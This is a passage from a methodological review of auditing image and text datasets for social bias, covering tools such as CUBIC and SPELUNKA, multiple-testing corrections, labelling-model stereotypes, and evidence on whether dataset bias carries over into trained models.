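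CUBIC needs no group labels, but it needs a class label for every training image and one word that fits all the images. An auditor of an unlabelled collection could use inferred labels as the classes. To compare two collections, the auditor could use each image's source collection as its class, since it is always known. The published experiments do not cover these uses.

To test CUBIC, Méndez and colleagues made more than 4,000 skewed versions of the CelebA portraits. CUBIC's top five concepts included the one that most influenced the classifier in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for B2T, but CUBIC still missed this strongest bias in most cases.

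Its scores are also hard to interpret on their own. In a test with bird photographs, a classifier with almost no bias about backgrounds scored 0.033 for "water background", while one with a clear bias scored −0.002. The scores are more useful for comparing the bias of two classifiers for the same task. A high score doesn't prove that the concept occurs in the dataset, because the list of concepts comes from elsewhere. For example, one of the most influential concepts for the bird photographs was "presidential yacht". The auditor therefore has to go back to the images and count how many show the concept.

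Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, do without classes by studying how a vision-language model ranks images in a search. The auditor chooses a model, a set of images on one theme and a search term. The tool then works as follows:

- A captioning model describes each image, and a language model extracts objects and descriptive phrases, such as "black shirt".
- The program merges terms with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television", and drops those that occur fewer than ten times.
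- The model under audit ranks the images by how well they match the search term.
- The program calculates how much more or less often each term occurs among the top-ranked images than in the whole set. It repeats this on 1,000 random resamples of the images to estimate how much the difference could vary by chance.

In a collection of faces, a search for "person" with the AIMv2 model favoured Asian women by 18.7 percentage points and smiling people by 12.3 points. The researchers also planted a bias by turning half of a set of television photographs black and white. When they searched for "expensive" with a CLIP model, none of the top 20 results were black and white.

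These findings describe the model, and their cause may not lie in its training data. Hooker points out that design choices, such as how long developers train a model, also affect which groups it handles badly. If the training data is public, an auditor could follow up on the AIMv2 result by checking who appears in images whose alt text contains "person". If SPELUNKA finds nothing, the data may still be skewed in ways that the chosen search term does not reveal. An auditor could also use the same steps to search the data directly, without the model, by comparing images whose alt text contains "nurse" with the rest of a collection.

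### Chance findings among thousands of tests

A wide enough search will find apparent patterns by chance. An auditor who tests 14 groups for associations with 2,000 concepts runs 28,000 tests. By a common convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. If no group had a real association with any concept, about 1,400 tests would still be significant.

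A ranking can hide this problem because some items always rank highest. Girrbach and colleagues' method selects 20 topics for each of 14 groups, or 280 in all, and would select that many even if the descriptions were random. *GELDA* gives the number of tests as one reason to keep the list of features short.

One remedy is a held-out check. The auditor randomly divides the data into two halves, searches the first, and tests only the resulting candidates on the second. Suppose that 280 of the 28,000 associations are real and that each test detects a real one 80 per cent of the time. A chance finding has only a 2.5 per cent probability of being significant again in the same direction, so the results would be:

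| | Real associations found | False alarms | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| After searching the first half | 224 | 1,386 | 86% |
| After checking the second half | 179 | 35 | 16% |

All copies of a text or image have to go into the same half. Otherwise, if a news story appears 300 times in the corpus, a pattern it creates in one half would also appear in the other and seem to be confirmed.

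The second half also gives a fairer estimate of how strong an association is, because a search tends to select associations exaggerated by chance. Parent and colleagues ran a similar check by repeating their search for "person" on another collection of faces. Of 15 differences, 14 had the same direction as before, but most were smaller. One CLIP model's bias toward people in shirts shrank from 6.1 to 0.4 percentage points. Some of the change may come from differences between the two collections.

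An auditor can also control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Each test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. In the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

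Here $k$ is the position in the list and $q$ is the share of false alarms that the auditor will accept. The auditor reports that result and all those above it. With 28,000 tests and $q$ at 5 per cent, a list of 200 findings would contain only results with p-values below about 0.00036, and on average at most about ten of them would be false. Avoiding a single false alarm would require a limit of about 0.0000018, which many real associations would not meet.

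This guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related only in certain ways. That assumption is doubtful here, because topics overlap and one group's share can rise only if another's falls. A version of the procedure that works under any dependence is about 11 times as strict for 28,000 tests.

In a very large collection, trivial differences are often a bigger problem than chance ones, because they can be statistically significant. If a topic occurs in 1.00 per cent of the descriptions of one group and 1.01 per cent of those of another, the difference would be significant with 20 million descriptions of each group. An auditor should therefore set a minimum size for a difference as well as test its significance. Parent and colleagues normally reported only shifts of at least 5 percentage points.

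Neither remedy corrects systematic errors. If a race classifier treats a rifle as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern, the association between that label and firearms will appear in both halves of the data and pass any significance test.

### Stereotypes added by the models

All these tools except the compression check use other models to propose, describe or label what is in the data, and those models have biases of their own. *GELDA* considers bias in the language model less serious than bias in the vision-language model, because the first mainly causes the tool to miss features, while the second can lead to wrong image labels and so to false findings.

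Girrbach and colleagues warn that such errors can add up when an audit uses several models. In their own audit, one version of InternVL3 helped create the race labels and another wrote the descriptions. If both associate a headscarf with the Middle East and with Islam, part of the link between the group and the religion comes from InternVL3. The researchers found few crime words in the descriptions and a positive tone overall, which makes gross prejudice unlikely. The model could still describe similar people differently, for example by calling one man "confident" and another "serious".

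A model trained on LAION-400M receives the original alt text, not the descriptions. Before blaming the dataset for a model's association between Middle Eastern men and firearms, an auditor should check whether the association also appears in the alt text.

Parent and colleagues prove that a captioning model that does better than chance will not, on average, reverse the direction of a finding. This depends on equal error rates in the two sets of images, as it does for classifiers that infer people's groups. Suppose 40 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women in a collection are smiling, but the captioning model detects 90 per cent of the women's smiles and 60 per cent of the men's. If women make up half the collection and 80 per cent of the top results, the share of "smiling" captions rises from 30 per cent in the collection to 33.6 per cent in the top results. The audit would then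 report a preference for smiling people that doesn't exist.

The proof also gives weak guarantees for small samples. If an auditor compares the top 100 results with a set of 2,000 images, the proof guarantees the direction of a difference with 95 per cent probability only if the difference is above about 15 percentage points. Smaller differences may well be real, because the formula is conservative.

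Parent and colleagues got similar results with three captioning models, so the associations are unlikely to come from the quirks of any one model, but all three could share a stereotype. A better test is to have people describe a few hundred images from each group without seeing the generated text, and check whether the same associations appear.

### Who decides which patterns are harmful

Parent and colleagues acknowledge that SPELUNKA does not assess whether an association is harmful, and that it cannot replace human judgement where much is at stake. CUBIC automates part of this decision by using a model to remove concepts that belong to the task. The choice is simple for glasses, but for a classifier that recognises nurses, the model would have to classify "hospital", "apron" and "caring" as legitimate clues or stereotypes, and people disagree about which they are.

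Girrbach and colleagues made such judgements themselves. They consider the link between Southeast Asian people and markets or food potentially harmful because it portrays the region as underdeveloped. Someone who lives there might see it as an accurate picture of daily life, or object more to the link with "waste management". The researchers also chose by hand the five keywords that represent each group's 20 topics. They published the full lists with the scores, so readers can disagree with the selection.

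*Five views on the foundations of data science* summarises Abeba Birhane's argument that no choice here is neutral, including the choice not to look for bias, and that nobody should make such choices alone. An auditor could show the 280 highest-ranked topics, with example images, to several people from each group and ask which ones they find demeaning and why. Writing down the criteria before the search would help the auditor avoid calling a pattern harmful just because it is the strongest one found.

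## Whether bias in a dataset predicts bias in the trained model

An audit matters more if the biases it finds carry over into models. Researchers have tested this by comparing the bias in a corpus with the bias in a model, first for one pair of groups and then across thousands of categories, and by retraining models on changed data. The comparisons can show that the data and the model have similar biases, and a match across more categories is less likely to be a coincidence. Only an experiment that changes the data and keeps everything else the same can show that the data causes the bias.

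### Two ethnic groups in C4

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues looked for the source of an ethnic bias that earlier researchers had found in question-answering models. They used those researchers' script to generate 294,000 questions about 15 ethnicities. Each question is about two people and which of them had some good or bad quality. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman take classes together, and the question is which was a bad driver. Nothing in the text supports either answer, so an unbiased model would favour no ethnicity across the whole set.

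The test used UnifiedQA, which other researchers had built on T5, a Google model trained on C4. An answer counted in a group's favour if the model chose that group for a good quality or chose the other group for a bad one. The results were among the most lopsided for "Jewish", which the model favoured, and "Arab", which it disfavoured.

Dodge and colleagues then searched C4 for paragraphs containing "Jewish" or "Arab" and counted the positive and negative words in them. Positive words made up 73.2 per cent of the 3.4 million sentiment words near "Jewish" and 65.7 per cent of the 1.2 million near "Arab". C4's New York Times articles had a smaller gap of 4.5 percentage points, and its Al Jazeera articles had none.

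Dodge and colleagues wrote only that the model's bias "correlates" with sentiment in C4, and they based this on two groups. With two groups, the direction of the bias would match the direction of sentiment half the time by chance, even if C4 had no influence on the model. UnifiedQA was also trained on question-answering datasets after C4, and the bias could have come from those. Counting sentiment for all 15 groups would have been a stronger test, because it would show whether the groups rank in the same order in the corpus and the model.

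### Thousands of categories in LAION-400M

Gender labels for the people in LAION-400M let Girrbach and colleagues compare far more categories. They took words such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner" from two published lists and kept those that occurred at least 100 times in the captions. This left 2,261 words from one list and 356 from the other. For each word, they selected the images that show only women or only men and have the word in their captions. The dataset bias for that word is the share of these images that show women.

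CLIP doesn't generate pictures, so the researchers measured whether its embedding of the word lies closer to pictures of women or of men:

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F}\cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{stddev}_{w \in F \cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

Here $c$ is the category, $F$ is a set of pictures of women and $M$ is a set of pictures of men. Suppose "sailor" has an average cosine similarity of 0.20 with the pictures of women and 0.22 with the pictures of men, and the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.02. The score is then −1, which means CLIP associates sailors with men.

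For the image generator Stable Diffusion, the researchers used a simpler measure, the share of women in the images generated for each category. They prompted two versions of the model with "A picture of a sailor" and matching prompts for the other categories, aiming for 100 images per category that showed exactly one person of clear gender.

In one CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the dataset's bias predicted the model's bias with an R² of 0.71 when the pictures of women and men came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63. Eleven other CLIP models showed similar patterns. The match was weaker for the shorter list of words, probably because it has more adjectives and other general words that often describe things instead of people.

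The same comparison for race was inconclusive because too few captions combined one of the categories with a person not perceived as white. There is therefore no comparable evidence that models inherit the dataset's strongest association with crime words, which is for people perceived as Middle Eastern.

### What R² measures

R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line can predict from another:

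$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

$y_i$ is the model's bias for category $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction from the dataset bias, and $\bar{y}$ is the model's average bias over all categories. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average every time. For a straight-line fit, R² is the square of the correlation, so Stable Diffusion's correlation of 0.80 gives an R² of 0.64.

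Girrbach and colleagues summarise their results by saying that the data predicts 60 to 70 per cent of the models' gender bias. That percentage refers to differences between categories and doesn't measure how biased the model is. Both of these hypothetical models would have an R² of exactly 1:

| Category | Women in the data | Women in model A's images | Women in model B's images |
|---|---|---|---|
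| Nurse | 80% | 95% | 65% |
| Teacher | 60% | 65% | 45% |
| Engineer | 20% | 5% | 5% |

Model A exaggerates the stereotypes, while model B shows 15 percentage points fewer women in every job. A pattern like model B's occurs in practice. *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the gender shares of occupations in the text corpus Dolma and in the output of OLMo 7B, a model trained on it. Yet the model under-represented women in every occupation compared with the corpus.

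The percentage also doesn't mean that the data caused 60 to 70 per cent of the bias. Most large web collections probably show more female nurses than male ones, so LAION-400M might predict the bias of a model trained on another collection almost as well. The Stable Diffusion result is an example, because that model was trained on parts of LAION-5B. Girrbach and colleagues used the model because they expected the two collections to be similar. A better test would compare how well LAION-400M predicts the bias of models trained on it with how well it predicts the bias of models trained on very different images.

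The data may also account for some of the remaining 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Random labelling errors lower R², and fitting a curve instead of a line raises it by one to three percentage points. Associations can also spread indirectly. If "ward" often appears with "nurse", and "nurse" with women, a model may link "ward" to women even if few pictures captioned with "ward" show women.

### Related models on both sides of the comparison

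Girrbach and colleagues used a small version of InternVL3 to decide whether each generated image showed a man or a woman. They had also used the same model to help label the training examples for the classifier they ran on LAION-400M. If the model tends to label people in nurses' uniforms as women, it could inflate the measured share of female nurses in both the data and the generated images, making the two look more alike.

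A rough calculation suggests that shared labelling mistakes raise the correlation only slightly. Suppose the true share of women varies between categories with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, both in the data and in the generated images. Suppose also that the two labellers make identical mistakes, which are unrelated to the true shares and vary between categories with a standard deviation of 5 points. A true correlation of 0.79 would then appear as 0.80, and R² would rise from 0.62 to 0.64. If the true shares in the data were unrelated to those in the images, the mistakes would produce a correlation of only 0.04. They would need a standard deviation of 50 points to produce 0.80, which is hard to reconcile with a classifier that agreed with human gender labels for at least 90 per cent of people in two other collections.

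In the CLIP results, the highest R² came from pictures that the researchers had selected with their own labelling models, so shared errors may have raised it. CLIP had also seen many of these pictures in training, which could have raised it too. But R² was at least 0.57 with pictures from other sources. This doesn't completely rule out shared errors, because the gender classifier is related to CLIP. People could settle the question by labelling a few hundred images for each of several dozen categories, half from the dataset and half generated by Stable Diffusion.

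### Word counts that predict a language model's bias, and some that don't

Newer studies of text cover many more cases than the C4 study did. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two standard tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which are made up of sentence pairs. In one pair, the first sentence says that Italy is full of "lazy" people and the second says "diligent" people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50 means no overall preference.

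For each pair, Yahia and colleagues took a sample of the model's own training text and subtracted, for example, the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy". They then checked whether pairs with a larger difference also produced a stronger preference in the model, allowing for word frequency and sentence length. They tested OLMo 2 and Pythia, two open models with about a billion parameters each. There was no correlation before training, but from step 2,000 onwards it was consistently positive on both tests. The correlation therefore develops as the model learns from the text, which a single comparison with a finished model can't show.

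A count can also predict bias in the wrong direction. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 write stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify gender. They compared the pretrained base model with versions from three later stages of training. The odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first of these stages as in the base model, and 3.14 times as high after the last. If half the base model's characters were women, the laterversions' shares would be 70 and 76 per cent.

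The example conversations used in the first stage contain only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too small a difference to explain the shift. They also found that most of the 15 occupations were mentioned mainly in reference to men. An auditor who relied on the occupation counts would have predicted a shift towards men.

Part of the first increase may come from a difference in prompts, because the base model received a first-person description to continue and the later versions received an instruction. This difference can't explain the further rise between the first stage and the last, because the instructions stayed the same. The word counts cover only the first stage's data, so the data for the later stages may account for some of that rise.

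### Fine-tuning on balanced text

Görge and colleagues tested whether cleaning up a corpus makes a model less biased. They used Small Heap, the corpus on which they had tried out their word lists, and changed it in two ways:

- One language model flagged sentences that might contain a stereotype. A larger one recorded features such as whether the sentence generalised about a whole group. A formula combined these features into a score, and a program deleted the 13,452 sentences with the highest scores.
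- Another program replaced male words with female ones. The simple version of this swap changed 189,667 sentences, and the cautious version, with its language-model checks, changed 80,279.

The corpus's Demographic Representation Score, where 0 is perfect balance, fell from 0.216 to 0.121 with the simple version and to 0.080 with the cautious one. However, a reviewer judged only 40 per cent of the simple version's decisions to be correct, and 77 per cent of the cautious version's. The stereotype filter agreed with human judgements on about 80 per cent of 134 test sentences.

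The researchers then fine-tuned three models with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters on the balanced text. They used LoRA, which saves computation by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small set of additional numbers. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on a similar amount of unchanged text from Small Heap. Many earlier studies compared the fine-tuned model only with the original, so any difference could have come from the balancing or from the additional training.

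These are the results for the cautious version on four standard tests. Among them, BBQ consists of questions, RedditBias compares the probabilities of biased comments about different groups, and HONEST measures how often a model completes a sentence with something hurtful.

| Model | Fine-tuning text | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50%) | BBQ (ideal 0) | RedditBias (ideal 0) | HONEST (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
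| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 52.5% | 0.012 | −1.42 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Unchanged | 51.3% | 0.002 | −1.17 | 0.182 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Balanced | 53.8% | 0.001 | −1.52 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 63.8% | 0.112 | −1.24 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Unchanged | 64.4% | 0.065 | −0.80 | 0.146 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Balanced | 61.6% | 0.050 | −1.08 | 0.159 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 64.1% | 0.112 | −4.75 | 0.147 |
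| Llama 3.1 8B | Unchanged | 60.3% | 0.016 | −1.16 | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Balanced | 62.5% | 0.077 | −1.55 | 0.121 |

The models fine-tuned on balanced text scored better than the original models in 9 of 12 cases, but better than the control in only 4. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from fine-tuning on text from Small Heap, whether or not it was balanced.

Some of that benefit may be a side effect of damage to the model. On a test of common-sense reasoning, the control version of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 6.4 percentage points lower than the original. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.75 between ability and measured bias across 16 standard language models, so a model that gets worse at language may also look less biased.

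Görge and colleagues also wrote a simpler test with 20 unfinished sentences such as "The nurse is a", and on this test the balanced text had a clear effect. When the 8-billion-parameter model completed sentences about stereotypically male jobs, female words made up 21 per cent of the gendered words before fine-tuning, 20 per cent after fine-tuning on unchanged text and 47 per cent after fine-tuning on balanced text. For stereotypically female jobs, the shares were 71, 60 and 74 per cent. The smallest model overshot, with 65 per cent female words for male jobs and 95 per cent for female jobs.

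### Why the standard scores did not improve

One explanation is that the tests are too crude. The revised CrowS-Pairs has 320 pairs about gender, so the difference between unchanged and balanced text in the largest model is only seven pairs. On BBQ, Yahia and colleagues found that small OLMo 2 models tended to choose the same answer letter whatever the question, which can bring the bias score close to zero in a model that other tests show to be biased. Tests of the same bias can also disagree. Yahia and colleagues found that leaving Reddit posts out of the training data moved the scores for race in opposite directions on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

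Another explanation is that the models acquired their biases in pretraining and the fine-tuning was too slight to change them. The fine-tuning text had 18.7 million tokens, while Llama 3's pretraining used about 15 trillion, roughly 800,000 times as many. Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2's bias scores rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pretraining and changed little in later stages. They also copied internal values from a base model into its finished version, and vice versa. The copied values restored a stereotyped preference about as well as the model's own values did, which suggests that later training largely preserved the mechanism behind that preference.

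But the developers of those models did not design the later training to remove these particular stereotypes. The job sentences also show that even a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change how often a model mentions women. It is therefore hard to argue that pretraining permanently determines a model's gender bias.

The most convincing explanation is that Görge and colleagues replaced male words with female ones but never the reverse, so the corpus gained female engineers but no male nurses. Models trained on it produced more female words for nearly every kind of job, which reduced the stereotype about engineers and strengthened the one about nurses. A score that only compares the total number of male and female words could not have revealed this problem, because it improves with every such swap. Auditors therefore have a reason to measure how each group is associated with each occupation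 before recommending a correction.

### Changing the data during pretraining

Experiments that change the pretraining data have produced clearer results, at least in small models. Trhlik and colleagues trained a model similar to BERT, an older language model from Google, on 100 million words. One training run takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. They measured the model's bias by averaging its scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

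In one experiment, researchers added a copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, with the gender reversed. Unlike the one-way swap in Small Heap, this gives every sentence about a female nurse a counterpart about a male nurse. The corpus grew by 59 per cent, so they also trained a control model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. Both models lost some language ability, but bias fell clearly only in the model trained on the reversed sentences. Four runs with different random seeds, which determine things like the model's initial weights, gave similar results.

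They also deleted every sentence that classifiers flagged as toxic or hateful, 3.39 per cent of the total. This lowered the bias score much more than deleting the same number of other sentences. Rewriting the toxic sentences with a language model helped surprisingly little, possibly because the rewritten text contained that model's biases.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used larger models without retraining them in full. Starting from saved early versions of OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they repeated a short stretch of pretraining, 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger. Where documents in that stretch mentioned certain professions, they reversed the stereotypical pronouns, for example changing "he" to "she" wherever a male-dominated profession appeared.

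The effect was measured by asking each model whom the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". Bias was the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that contradicted it. This difference fell in both models, for both male-dominated and female-dominated professions.

This is strong evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers repeated the same stretch of pretraining with the original text. They ran each version three times, since even identical runs gave slightly different models. But some bias remained, and Nadkarni and colleagues stress that there may be other causes. They tested the models immediately after the altered stretch, so the effect might fade during the rest of pretraining if the later documents keep their original pronouns.

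Broader changes to a corpus have much less predictable effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Five were trained on different mixtures of two corpora, Dolma and DCLM-Baseline. The StereoSet score was 61.0 per cent with Dolma alone and 61.9 per cent with DCLM-Baseline alone, but 63.5 per cent with a quarter Dolma and three-quarters DCLM-Baseline. If each corpus contributed bias in proportion to its share of the mixture, no mixture could produce a higher score than either corpus alone.

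Chance may explain much of this. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten versions of a smaller Pythia model that differed only in their random seeds, and the StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 percentage points. With that much variation, the scores of five models trained on identical data would typically span about 2 points, and the scores for the five mixtures span 2.5. Scores for narrower topics vary even more. On CrowS-Pairs, changing only the seed changed the score for stereotypes about physical appearance by up to 19 points, or 14 of the 72 sentence pairs. A developer who trains one model on each version of a corpus can easily mistake a difference caused by the seed for an effect of the data.

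The choice of training data visibly affects how unequally image models perform across groups. Sarridis and colleagues found seven sets of models that differed mainly in their training data, and those trained on larger or more carefully selected collections tended to do better on their worst group. In a test with pictures of cars, models trained on one selected collection averaged 78.7 per cent on their worst group, compared with 54.1 per cent for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap entirely to the selection, but the averages cover models with different designs. The filters were also meant to improve the general quality of the data, so the result does not show that correcting a bias found in an audit would help as much.

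Few auditors can afford to train even one large model. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that developers, too, often can't retrain for every possible mixture of data, and suggests learning to predict a model's performance from the proportions of its sources. To predict bias this way, developers would need several training runs for each mixture used to fit the predictor. Otherwise, it would fit differences caused by the random seed.
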